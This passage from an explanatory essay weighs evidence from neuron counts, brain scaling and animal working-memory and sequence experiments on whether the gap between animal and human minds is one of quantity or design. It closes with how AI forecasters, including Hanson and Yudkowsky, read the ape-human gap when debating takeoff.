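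The ratio also depends on the dog. It is 16 when the lower human average is divided by the golden retriever's count, and 38 when the higher fractionator average is divided by the small dog's count. "Tens of times" is about as precise as the evidence allows. The difference is large either way, but its exact size hardly affects the argument between Nagle and Minsky, since neither had a theory of how much ability each doubling should bring.

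The only chimpanzee in Pittella's review had 7.4 billion cortical neurons, 14 times as many as the average dog. The human averages are only 1.4 to 2.2 times the chimpanzee's count. The number of neurons therefore doubles nearly four times from dog to chimpanzee, but only about once from chimpanzee to human. Anyone who attributes human language to neuron number alone has to explain why the last doubling made so much more difference than the earlier ones.

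### Why a bigger dog brain would not be a human one

Nagle assumes that mammal brains are larger and smaller versions of one design. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues compared 41 species and found at least two *scaling rules* relating the weight of the cortex to its number of neurons. In the non-primates, from shrews to antelopes, weight rises with the number of neurons to the power of about 1.7. Ten times as many neurons make the cortex about 49 times as heavy, because the average neuron becomes about five times as large. In primates the power is about 1.1, so the same increase makes the cortex only about 12 times as heavy.

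Jardim-Messeder and colleagues later found that dogs follow the non-primate rule. A dog's cortex enlarged by that rule to 16 billion neurons would weigh between 15 and 21 kilograms, depending on whether the exponent comes from the carnivore study or the earlier one. That is about twice the weight of a sperm whale's entire brain. A cortex as heavy as a human's but built by the dog's rule would have only about 3 billion neurons, less than half as many as a chimpanzee's. Both calculations extend the rule beyond the dogs, and the first goes far beyond any existing animal, but the difference is too large to depend on details.

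Signals would also take longer to cross the larger cortex. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues cite a model in which travel time is proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power of 0.47 in rodents but only 0.17 in primates. A thirtyfold increase in neurons would multiply travel time by about five under rodent scaling and by less than two under primate scaling.

The smallest primates pack their neurons about as densely as other small mammals. The groups diverge only as the cortex grows, so the most likely explanation is that early primates acquired some change that limited how much their neurons enlarged as they became more numerous. Humans and all other primates inherited this change. Herculano-Houzel's team regards 16 billion neurons as about what one should expect in a primate cortex of human weight, but Pittella cites an estimate from primate proportions that predicts 24 billion,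 well above both averages from the fractionator.

The primate rule makes only a quantitative difference between the finished brains of dogs and humans. Human neurons are smaller than the dog's rule would make them, but the brain gains no new part, connection or operation. The instructions for growing the brain do differ, and without that difference evolution could hardly have fitted 16 billion neurons into a skull. So Nagle was wrong if he meant that a human brain is an enlarged dog brain, since it is closer to an enlarged monkey brain.

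This correction weakens the engineering half of his argument less. The primate rule solves a problem of weight and wiring, which a machine might not have, or might have in a different form. The rule also can't be what Minsky was looking for, since chimpanzees follow it too.

### Elephants

The African elephant is a weak counterexample to the idea that more neurons bring more ability, because few of its neurons are in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male, about three times as many as in a human brain. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, fewer than a chimpanzee's.

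Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but this elephant had 45. The team suggests that the extra neurons process either very low-pitched sounds, which elephants use to communicate, or sensations from the trunk.

The elephant fits the theory only if ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex alone. Before this study, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that ability follows the combined number in the cortex and the cerebellum, which would put elephants far ahead of people. The team then concluded that the cortex alone was the better guide. That may well be right, but the elephant is weaker evidence for the theory because it helped to shape it.

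### Whales

Whales are a harder test because estimates of their neuron counts differ by a factor of four or more. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used stereology on ten long-finned pilot whales, which belong to the dolphin family, and found an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex. This is almost twice the human figure from the same method, and they concluded that neuron number does not explain human superiority. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, also reported that killer whales have more cortical neurons than any other mammal, including humans.

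Herculano-Houzel's group had predicted only about 3 billion cortical neurons for a pilot whale, using the rule for even-toed hoofed mammals, the whales' closest living relatives. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) tested the rule on another species in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. They divided half of one whale's cortex into 148 blocks and dissolved them all. They estimated 3.2 billion neurons for the whole cortex, as the rule predicts. An earlier team, using stereology, had estimated 12.8 billion for the same species.

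Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the higher figure on sparse sampling, because the earlier team counted at most 215 neurons per brain. This explanation is not very convincing. Counting few cells makes an estimate noisier, but it shouldn't push the estimate up if researchers choose the sites at random. With 215 neurons, the random error from counting is about 7%, but the two results differ fourfold.

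They also argue that their method must have worked because their count of non-neuronal cells roughly matches the earlier one. But if the antibody had missed 9.6 billion neurons, counting them as non-neuronal would have raised that count of 133 billion by less than 8%, too little to notice. The best evidence for the lower neuron figure is that the group predicted it in advance from other species. That figure is probably closer to the truth, but it rests on one whale, and nobody has yet dissolved a pilot whale's or killer whale's cortex to settle the matter.

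If the higher counts are right after all, something besides the number of neurons must separate people from whales. Mortensen and colleagues mention one candidate, the fourth layer of the cortex, which receives much of the incoming information in other mammals but is poorly developed or missing in whales. That would be a qualitative difference in architecture, but it is found in whales, not in dogs.

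### Parrots

Bird neurons are much like ours but are arranged differently. In the part of a bird's forebrain that corresponds to the cortex, they form clusters rather than columns or a six-layered sheet. If this arrangement were much worse for thinking, a bird should be less intelligent than a monkey with the same number of neurons.

AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) tried to test this with two matched pairs, each a bird and a monkey. The blue-and-yellow macaw has 3.1 billion neurons in its whole brain and the squirrel monkey has 3.2 billion, while the grey parrot and the owl monkey each have about half as many. The researchers collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild, removed details that showed which were birds, and asked 83 people to judge the behaviour. Overall, participants rated the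 two animals with more neurons as more intelligent, mainly because those animals used tools. They rated neither birds nor primates higher as a group.

Most of the participants were paid online workers who relied on short descriptions, and people have studied some of these animals far more than others. The match is also imperfect, because most of a bird's neurons are in the forebrain and most of a monkey's are in the cerebellum. Even so, the result agrees with laboratory evidence, cited by Jardim-Messeder and colleagues, that crows and their relatives perform about as well as primates with much larger brains. Layers and columns apparently aren't essential, which helps Nagle a little because it suggests that number matters more than arrangement. But parrots and monkeys may have evolved similar ways of controlling their goals with different wiring, and a neuron count wouldn't reveal that.

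### Is the human frontal cortex unusually large?

If humans have better machinery for managing goals, much of it is probably in the *prefrontal cortex*, the front part of the frontal lobe. People need this region to plan and to keep a goal in mind. In 1912 the German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated that it makes up 29% of the cortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 7% in dogs. Later researchers have argued about whether these differences show that the region expanded in a special way in humans.

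A brain part's larger share of the brain does not by itself show a change in the scaling rule. *Toward the quantification of cognition* (Granger, 2020) distinguishes a part's relative size from the size that scaling predicts. If the prefrontal cortex grew in proportion to brain size raised to the power of 1.2, its share of a brain ten times as large would be about 1.6 times as great under the same rule.

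In 2002, Katerina Semendeferi and colleagues found from brain scans that the whole frontal cortex, including the areas that control movement, takes up about 35% to 38% of the cortex in humans and all the great apes. This contradicted the old idea that human frontal lobes as a whole are unusually large, but part of the frontal lobe could still have grown at the expense of the rest. In 2001, Semendeferi's team had found that area 10, at the very front, occupied about 1.2% of one human brain and well under 1% of the ape brains. Rodriguez and Granger argue in *The grammar of mammalian brain capacity* (2016) that even area 10 is the size one would predict for so large a brain.

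In 2016 Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted neurons instead of measuring volume and found that the prefrontal region had about 8% of the cortical neurons in humans and in the other primates they examined. They concluded that humans stand out only in having more prefrontal neurons in total. Jeroen Smaers and colleagues disagreed in 2017, reporting that the prefrontal cortex had expanded exceptionally in great apes and humans compared with other primates.

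Part of the disagreement is about where the prefrontal cortex begins. Gabi's team defined it as everything in front of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Chad Donahue and colleagues showed in 2018 that this definition leaves out a good deal of prefrontal cortex, especially in humans. Using borders based on cell patterns and function, they found that the prefrontal share of the cortex's grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, was up to 1.9 times as large in humans as in macaques and up to 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees. The prefrontal share of white matter, the connecting fibres beneath, was up to 2.4 times as large as in macaques and 1.7 times as large as in chimpanzees.

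These figures suggest different answers for cells and connections. The steps in brain size from macaque to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human are similar, about fourfold and between three- and fourfold by weight. The prefrontal share of grey matter rises by a factor of about 1.6 in the first step and only 1.2 in the second, which doesn't look like a special human expansion. The prefrontal share of white matter rises by about 1.4 and then 1.7. Three species are too few to establish a rule, and Gabi's team found nothing unusual about human prefrontal white matter. But if Donahue's figures are right, the human prefrontal cortex differs from a chimpanzee's more in its connections than in its amount of grey matter, a kind of difference Minsky expected anatomists to overlook.

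Granger's own argument is less secure than it sounds. He writes that simple scaling equations explain more than 99% of the variation in the size of brain areas across humans and apes. But when sizes span a wide range, an equation can fit this well overall and still be wrong by a large fraction for one area in one species. If a species had 50% more prefrontal cortex than the equation predicted, the difference would barely show on a graph of the data, but it might matter a great deal to the animal.

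### New abilities from more of the same

Rodriguez and Granger start from the similarity of mammal brains and ask how it could be compatible with something as new as language. They suggest that a quantitative change in anatomy, adding more of the same units, could by itself produce a qualitatively new ability.

Their example comes from the theory of computation, which ranks machines by the patterns they can handle. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory can't check whether a run of As is followed by exactly as many Bs if the runs can be any length. Adding a stack, the pile of saved items that Minsky wanted for networks, makes this easy. The machine adds an item for each A and removes one for each B, and if the numbers match, the stack is empty at the end. Nested stacks, in which an item on one stack can contain another stack, can handle more complicated patterns.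 Linguists have found that the grammar of human languages needs slightly more than one ordinary stack.

Rodriguez and Granger connect this to the brain in four steps:

1. In their simulations, loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station beneath it, sort inputs into categories and link the categories into sequences. Repeating the process produces sequences within sequences, which is what a grammar describes.
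2. The hippocampus can replay recent events forwards and backwards. This might be how a brain adds items to a stack and takes them off.
3. As mammal brains get larger, the cortex grows faster than the hippocampus. A brain with more cortex could use the hippocampal stack, hold the result in the cortex and then use the stack again.
4. Above some size, this would amount to nested stacks, and the brain could handle human grammar.

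If they are right, evolution only enlarged the brain, as Nagle thought, but this produced a better way of storing unfinished tasks, as Minsky thought. Whether the difference is quantitative or qualitative would then depend on whether one looks at the brain's parts or at what they do together. As with new cortical areas, an engineer might get this ability just by making a system larger.

The second step is the weakest, because replay in both directions only loosely resembles a stack, and Rodriguez and Granger present the connection as a conjecture. They also acknowledge that biologists may still find a human cell type or gene that explains language better.

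Humans don't seem to have an exceptionally high ratio of cortex to hippocampus, as they should if that ratio determines how deeply stacks can nest. In the elephant study's figures, humans have about 65 cortical neurons for each neuron in the hippocampus (the human count also includes the amygdala, a neighbouring structure), while the elephant has about 86 and the minke whale about 180. The rule would therefore predict more elaborate grammar in whales than in humans. Rodriguez and Granger could reply that the total amount of cortex matters too, or that the rule works only within primates, but they would then need to say how much cortex is enough.

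They do expect a threshold in brain size below which human grammar is impossible, so in principle animal experiments could provide evidence against their view. But an animal that accepts two As followed by two Bs may have learned only that As come before Bs, so researchers also have to check that it rejects two As followed by three Bs. Even an animal that passes this test could have memorised the few lengths it met in training, which doesn't require a stack.

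## Tests of working memory and control in animals

Researchers can use animals to test Minsky's guess about short-term memory and subgoals. If he was right, animals should fail some tests however much they practise. If Nagle was right, animals should be able to do the same things as people, only with fewer items, more slowly or for a shorter time.

Coolidge and Wynn (2005) proposed a theory of human origins in *Working Memory, its Executive Functions, and the Emergence of Modern Thinking*. In their theory, a genetic mutation changed networks in the prefrontal cortex between 60,000 and 130,000 years ago and enlarged either working memory in general or only the store for speech sounds. Minsky guessed that this kind of change happened millions of years earlier.

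An animal might match people in one part of working memory but not in another. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) divides working memory into a store that holds items, an attention system that keeps out distractions, and a strategic system that arranges goals and subgoals. Of the three, the strategic system is closest to Minsky's "management" level, but the store is easier to measure.

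### How many items an ape can hold in mind

In 2007 a young chimpanzee named Ayumu appeared to beat university students at a memory test. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, tested three chimpanzee mothers and their young, which had all learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order on a screen. In the test, five numerals appeared in random positions, and white squares covered them after 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Guessing succeeds once in 120 attempts on average, and 210 milliseconds is too short for the eyes to search the screen.

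Nine students each did one session of 50 trials. Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* reports that they got about 80% right at the longest exposure and about 40% at the shortest, while Ayumu stayed near 80% at both. His mother, Ai, did worse than the average student, and her score also fell at shorter exposures.

Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. But the chimpanzee Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and the students he was compared with hadn't practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) found that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising. His performance is still impressive for a chimpanzee, but the task tested memory for positions that appeared all at once. Ayumu already knew the order of the numerals, so he didn't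 have to remember which event happened first.

Read (2008), in *Working Memory*, argued from Ai's earlier results that the task needs less memory than it seems to. With five numerals, she could touch the first while all of them were still visible, and the last was the only square left, so she had to remember only three positions. If she remembered two and guessed the next, she would succeed half the time, and she succeeded about 65% of the time. With six numerals, she would succeed one time in six if she remembered two positions and guessed the rest, and half the time if she remembered three. She succeeded about 30% of the time. Both results are consistent with Ai usually remembering two positions and remembering three on 30–40% of trials.

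This calculation assumes that every error is a failure of memory, which is doubtful. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023) reports that chimpanzees also made more mistakes with longer lists when the numerals stayed visible. Training later raised Ai's score with five numerals to 80%. Read set aside Ayumu's better results because he might have been using something like photographic memory, but having to leave out the best performer weakens an estimate of capacity.

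Read found further support in wild chimpanzees. At Bossou in Guinea, chimpanzees crack nuts with a loose anvil stone and a hammer stone, so they have to coordinate three objects. Over 16 years, 22 of the 29 animals aged three or more learned to do it. Those who failed typically used only two of the objects, for instance by hitting a nut on an anvil with a hand. In the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, where roots and rock outcrops serve as fixed anvils, all the chimpanzees crack nuts. A working memory that holds only two items would explain the failures at Bossou. But the stones and the nut are always in view, so the chimpanzees that failed could equally have had trouble paying attention or understanding what the anvil is for.

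Read and colleagues estimate that chimpanzees can hold two items in working memory, give or take one, compared with the traditional figure of seven, give or take two, for human adults. They compare chimpanzees to children of four or five. The human figure comes from tests in which people can rehearse the items or group them together. For tests that prevent this, the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates a human capacity of about four, only about twice the chimpanzee figure. Either way, the difference is one of quantity. But Read argues that *recursion*, applying a procedure to its own result, needs a capacity of more than two items, so a modest increase could have made a new kind of thinking possible.

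Animals may also differ from people in how long they remember something. In a *delayed matching* test, the animal sees an object or picture, waits, and then has to choose the same one from a pair. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023) tested two bonobos with blue and yellow squares. The bonobos chose correctly on 85–88% of trials without a delay, 71–72% after two seconds and 57–58% after five, and did no better than chance after ten. People can do this kind of test without error after a delay of 48 hours.

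However, the result depends heavily on what the animal has to remember. The bonobos saw the same two colours over and over, so both were equally familiar and they had to remember which had come last. *Working Memory as an Indicator for Comparative Cognition* (2020) describes an experiment with objects in which, at delays of up to 15 seconds, one rhesus monkey did as well as two children who were too young to talk, though it needed many more trials to learn the procedure. In 2003 Sylvain Fiset and colleagues found that dogs still searched behind the correct box more often than chance four minutes after an object had disappeared there. A dog's memory for where something went is good enough to support a simple subgoal.

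### Which came first?

In *Memory for stimulus sequences*, Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017) proposed that animals lack an accurate record of the order of events, which is more basic than a large memory store. They collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. In one, pigeons got food for responding to light A followed by light B, but not to BA, AA or BB. The pigeons needed 1,000 trials with each sequence to reach 85% accuracy, while people passed 95% within 25. On a similar task with tones, macaques reached 70% after 400 trials per sequence and people 90% after 30. The animals had no trouble with the lights and sounds themselves. Rats learn to tell two single stimuli apart in 10 to 50 trials but may need thousands to tell two sequences apart.

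Ghirlanda and colleagues think that animals rely on *memory traces*, which grow while a stimulus is present and fade afterwards. If *m* is the strength of a trace, between 0 and 1, it rises at the rate *r*(1 − *m*) while the stimulus is present and falls at the rate *sm* once it has gone, where *r* and *s* are constants. Suppose that in one second with the stimulus a trace covers half the remaining distance to 1, and that in one second without it the trace falls to a quarter of its strength. If each stimulus lasts a second, these are the traces at the end of each sequence:

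| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| BA | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.53 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 |

The distance is the length of a straight line between two points on a graph of the traces. The smaller it is, the harder it should be to tell the two sequences apart. So an animal should find it hardest to distinguish AB from BB and easiest to distinguish AB from AA, and this is the order of difficulty in the experiments. A memory that recorded the first and second items separately would keep all four sequences well apart. This fits people better, because they learn all the distinctions at about the same speed. After fitting the constants to the data, Ghirlanda and colleagues predicted the animals' accuracy in 68 data sets with an average error of 5.9%.

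Their collection includes an experiment in which dogs had to respond to the sounds AB and BA but not to AA or BB. A dog could pass this test just by noticing that the two sounds differed, so the experiment is little evidence about memory for order. Dogs also learn to salivate at a bell that comes before food and not at one that comes after it, but this only requires remembering what happened just before the food. Ghirlanda and colleagues found no significant differences between species in how fast they learned sequences, so there is little reason to expect dogs to be an exception.

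Without a record of order, an animal would struggle with much of what people do. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" differ only in order, as do 5 − 3 and 3 − 5. The four steps to the medicine in the locked cabinet (car, coat, key, cabinet) have 24 possible orders, and only one works. Traces would help a little, because the most recent item leaves the strongest one, but they soon become too faint to compare. At the rates in the table, the first of four items would end with a trace of 0.008 and the second with 0.031.

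Animals can still learn long routines. Lind and colleagues point out that each action can create the situation that prompts the next, so the animal never needs to remember the whole sequence. They add that an AI system can store a sequence exactly, as a chess program stores the moves of a game. If dogs lack only this ability, it would be as easy to add to a machine as Minsky's stack.

The 2017 collection contained no tests of great apes designed to settle the question, so Lind and colleagues tested four bonobos. In each trial, the whole screen turned blue or yellow for a second, then blue or yellow again for another second. The left button was correct for one of the two sequences that contained both colours, and the right button was correct for the other three sequences. After an average of 2,370 trials, the bonobos were correct on 46–52% of their last trials with each sequence. Five students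 averaged 79% correct after about 22 trials.

One bonobo, Kanzi, may have learned nothing about order, even though he scored 61–63% on every sequence over the whole experiment. After each mistake the program repeated the sequence until the ape got it right, and the researchers counted these repeats. An ape that guessed at first and switched buttons after a mistake would therefore score 67%. The researchers also tested whether the bonobos relied on fading memory traces, but the results were inconclusive, so the cause of their failure remains uncertain.

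### When the order has a purpose

Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, suspected that the animals might not realise that order matters when it has no obvious connection with the reward. They put two items, one after the other, into a tube standing on a box. If a ball of paper went in first, it blocked the tube and the food stayed within reach. If the food went in first, it fell through into the box. The animal could ask for the contents of the tube or choose a less attractive reward. In a second version, the order still predicted where the good reward would be, but the reward came from a separate box and the blockage did not affect it.

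One chimpanzee, Masindi, learned the version with the blockage after 324 trials. Two others completed 300 trials without passing, and no chimpanzee completed the other version. The capuchins and squirrel monkeys never reached the main test because nearly all of them failed during training. Children aged 3 to 11 were correct on 78% of trials when the blockage mattered and 52% when it didn't, while adults scored 81% and 69%. Children in the group for which the blockage didn't matter did about equally badly at every age until they were 11.

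Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* that one success among the chimpanzees, after so many trials, is what we should expect from a species without a proper memory for order. The comparison with the bonobos is weak, since both the species and the procedures differed. Masindi might also have solved the problem without remembering the order. If she pictured the tube after each step, she only needed to know whether it was blocked when the food went in.

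The results for children are harder to dismiss. People who readily notice order should not need a physical cause to do so, but most of these children apparently did. They had only 12 trials in the main test, fewer than the students in the bonobo experiment needed, so they might have learned with more practice. But the experiment shows that someone can fail a test of order because they don't realise what the test is about.

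In *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?*, Antoun, Murugan and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to language. In "book a place" and "place a book", position determines which word is the verb. The researchers taught two macaques and Kanzi to sort shapes as rounded, squared or pointed, and then to touch one of each in that order. They then replaced one shape with an ambiguous one, such as a shape between rounded and squared. People who had touched it first, in place of the rounded shape, tended to call it rounded afterwards. The animals sorted it the same way whatever its position had been.

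The macaques needed about 30,000 trials just to learn the categories. By the end they touched the shapes in the right order on about 80% of trials, compared with 17% by chance, so they had learned an order they could act on. But they didn't use it to interpret anything else. Learning to communicate with a large vocabulary of symbols didn't give Kanzi this ability either. Other work continues to find similar limits. *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* (2026) reports only modest learning and notes that fading memory traces might also explain several earlier successes in other species.

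### Sequences inside sequences

Understanding some sentences is like keeping track of subgoals. *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022) gives the example "The mouse the cat chased ran". The listener has to keep the mouse in mind while working out what the cat did, then connect the mouse with "ran". The test with runs of As and Bs doesn't require this, because an animal can pass it without connecting each B with a particular A.

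Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, used pairs of brackets to test these connections. Monkeys and people learned to touch four brackets on a screen in the orders { } and { [ ] }. The researchers then showed them a new combination, the round and square brackets together, and rewarded any order. They wanted to see which of several possible rules each participant had learned:

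- Someone who had learned to close the most recently opened bracket first would produce a nested order, such as ( [ ] ).
- Someone who had learned only the usual position of each bracket would produce crossed orders, such as ( [ ) ], as often as nested ones.
- Someone who had learned which brackets come next to each other would produce [ ].

The participants included Tsimane' adults from the Bolivian Amazon who had no formal training in reading or mathematics. Two of the 24 possible orders are nested, so choosing an order at random would give a nested one about 8% of the time.

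| Group | Nested, of all answers | Nested, of nested and crossed answers |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 93% | 93% |
| Tsimane' adults | 63% | 74% |
| US children aged 3 to 5 | 43% | 72% |
| Monkeys | 26% | 48% |
| Monkeys after two more training lists | 25% | 72% |

At first the three monkeys seem to have learned positions, since they produced crossed and nested orders about equally often. After more training, they produced far fewer crossed orders but no more nested ones overall. Two monkeys now clearly preferred nested to crossed orders, while the third used the rule about neighbours. When Ferrigno and colleagues tested them with brackets they had never seen, only one monkey, Beyoncé, clearly preferred the nested order, choosing it on 34 of the 50 trials on which she gave a nested or crossed answer.

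This is good evidence against a strict claim that no animal can produce nested sequences. But Beyoncé may not have needed to return to an unfinished item. With four brackets, she could touch the two opening ones, then the partner of the one she had just touched, then the remaining bracket. She had to remember only her latest choice. Three pairs would make a better test, because after closing the innermost pair she would have to know which of the other two she had opened more recently.

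People may not have a ready-made stack either. A stack suits nested sequences, while a queue, which returns the first item first, suits crossed ones. *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey, 2025) found that adults could learn both kinds and extend them to longer sequences, but that the crossed ones were easier. If the human brain's special advantage were a built-in stack, we would expect the nested ones to be easier.

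There is some evidence that animals manage subgoals in other kinds of task. Read describes an experiment by Shigeru Obayashi and colleagues in which Japanese macaques had to use one rake to move food through a tube and a second rake to bring it within reach. The upper side of the prefrontal cortex was more active when they needed both rakes than when they needed one. *The prefrontal cortex* (2023) adds that working memory seems to occupy most of the side of this region in rhesus monkeys but only the back part of that area in humans, which would leave room for more abstract kinds of control. This difference could be the new management Minsky expected, or it could result from having more cortex to divide up.

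*Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* (2026) reports that chimpanzees' stone tool use has a structure that cannot be explained by a simple chain of habits in which each action depends only on the one before. These sequences overlap in complexity with those of early human toolmaking. So chimpanzees probably organise actions into groups within groups, even though they seem poor at handling sequences in laboratory tests. But animals rarely use one tool to make another, which requires working on something that is useful only for a later step.

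### Theories of what is different

In 2008 Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that Darwin was wrong to see only a difference of degree between human and animal minds. They claimed that animals can notice that things look alike, but only humans can reason about relations between relations, such as seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse. If so, animals should be unable to match a pair of identical shapes with a different pair of identical shapes. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) cites several exceptions. Chimpanzees with a token for "same" can do it, crows can do it without one, and many children under five fail. Penn and colleagues could reply that a crow only has to see that both pairs look uniform, but a test that crows pass and many young children fail is still poor evidence for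 a uniquely human ability.

Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky attribute language to one operation, Merge, which joins two elements into a unit that can itself be joined to something else. "Ate" and "marshmallows" make a unit, and adding "Wendy" to that unit makes a sentence. A single mutation could have produced Merge, so it would be a pure example of Minsky's small critical change. The theory implies that animals don't have Merge even in a weak form and that training cannot give it to them.

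Beyoncé's results count only slightly against this theory, because her task required so little memory. A bigger problem is that people struggle with sentences like "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of embedding. Berwick and Chomsky can say that people have the operation but too little memory to use it fully. But then a shortage of memory might also explain the monkeys' failures. *The language faculty that wasn't* (2015) instead proposes that people learn nested sentences gradually, one construction at a time, using a general ability to learn sequences, which would mean that the important change came before grammar.

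Stanislas Dehaene and others think that humans compress what they see and hear into short descriptions with rules inside rules. In *The language of geometry* (2017), people watched a dot move between the corners of an octagon and guessed where it would go next. Adults, preschool children and Munduruku adults in the Amazon, who have few words for shapes, all detected symmetries and rotations and combined them into larger patterns. Eight positions take up little memory if they reduce to "one corner clockwise each time". This theory predicts that regular patterns should help people much more than they help animals. It also makes estimates of memory capacity harder to interpret, because someone who compresses a sequence better can appear to have a larger memory.

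Cantlon and Piantadosi think that all such special operations are unnecessary. They argue that evolution increased the amount of information the human brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time, and that this was enough to produce new abilities. Their theory is Nagle's biological claim with a mechanism added. It has three main predictions:

1. Other species should have some success even at supposedly human abilities.
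2. They should do measurably worse at simple memory and learning.
3. Small increases in capacity should sometimes cause large changes in what an animal can learn.

Most of the experiments with animals fit the first two predictions. In the bracket experiment, children with better working memory were more likely to use the nested order, as the theory predicts. But "some success" is a weak prediction that many theories could make. To explain failures by a lack of capacity, researchers also need to measure capacity independently of the failures.

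The bonobos' difficulty with blue and yellow is the hardest result for the theory to explain. Telling four sequences apart requires two bits of information, the same as telling four colours apart. If animals learn to distinguish the colours quickly but the sequences hardly at all, the total amount of information can't be the whole explanation. They may store order badly, as Lind and colleagues believe, or not expect it to matter, as Reindl and colleagues suspect. Either would be a difference in how the brain uses its capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that holding one stimulus in memory while attending to the next uses capacity that the count of bits leaves out, but they would need to show how much.

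### Learning from other people

Many human abilities depend on culture, which no individual brain could produce. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on questions of space, quantity and cause, but the children did about twice as well on social learning and communication. Herrmann's team concluded that humans have special social skills that let them acquire their other abilities. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe most of their success to know-how accumulated over generations.

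The equal scores of chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children don't show that the two species have the same general capacity, because many of the apes were much older and a toddler's brain is still developing. Learning from others may also require a lot of memory because, as Cantlon and Piantadosi point out, the learner has to follow a demonstration at someone else's pace. They cite a puzzle-box experiment in which some chimpanzees and capuchins learned the first two stages from others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned the third. Either social differences or a limit on how many steps an animal can follow could explain this result.

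The clearest evidence for the role of culture comes from comparisons between people. US adults chose the nested order much more often than Tsimane' adults, though familiarity with brackets may explain some of the difference. Archaeological evidence also suggests that culture matters. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) reports that marks made by early hunter-gatherers in Central Europe could carry about as much information as the earliest forerunner of cuneiform, which appeared some 35,000 years later. People seem to have had enough capacity for such a system long before they developed writing, so the delay probably had more to do with culture than with brains.

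But culture doesn't explain why other animals learn so little from it. Kanzi spent decades among people who taught him symbols, and he still had trouble with the order of two colours. Most pet dogs grow up in human families and hear people talk every day. Some learn the names of many objects, but none learns to hold a conversation. A machine that learned only as dogs do would presumably learn no more than they do from living with people.

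## How forecasters have read the gap between apes and humans

Since about 2008, AI forecasters have argued over much the same gap as Nagle and Minsky did, but they usually compare humans with chimpanzees rather than dogs. If a modest change to an ape's brain produced a species that went to the Moon, a modest change to a program might bring a similar leap, perhaps with little warning. Forecasters call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI *takeoff*, and they disagree mainly about whether it will be gradual or sudden.

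The dispute took shape in late 2008 in a debate between Robin Hanson, the economist who devised the example of the five locks, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson counted the arrival of humans as one of about four times that growth sped up, along with the arrival of animal brains, farming and industry. From this pattern he expected another transition to take a few years at most and to leave the economy doubling every week to month. Yudkowsky thought the pattern left out what causes growth. He expected better-designed minds to matter far more than additional workers, because no number of chimpanzees could do a human's intellectual work.

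### A brain four times as large

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that an AI system might make large gains through an *intelligence explosion*, in which it improves its own design and so becomes better at finding the next improvement. His evidence comes from human evolution, which produced a brain about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

Yudkowsky argues that brain size alone can't explain the difference between apes and humans. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to make a person, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms, the procedures it uses to work things out.

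Nagle thought a few million years was too short for evolution to produce much new brain design, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it was too long for evolution to have only made the brain larger. Neither inference is very secure, because nobody knows how strongly selection favoured larger brains at each stage.

Yudkowsky's better argument is economic. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favor a smaller brain and the saved energy would go to muscles or the immune system. But brains in the human line grew. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms raised the value of a bigger brain, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on it overall.

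That gives a mechanism for Minsky's suggestion that something made additional brain tissue useful instead of a handicap. It also explains why design and size are hard to separate, since better control and a larger brain each make the other more useful. However, brains could also have grown because energy became easier to obtain, for example through a richer diet, which would require no new algorithm.

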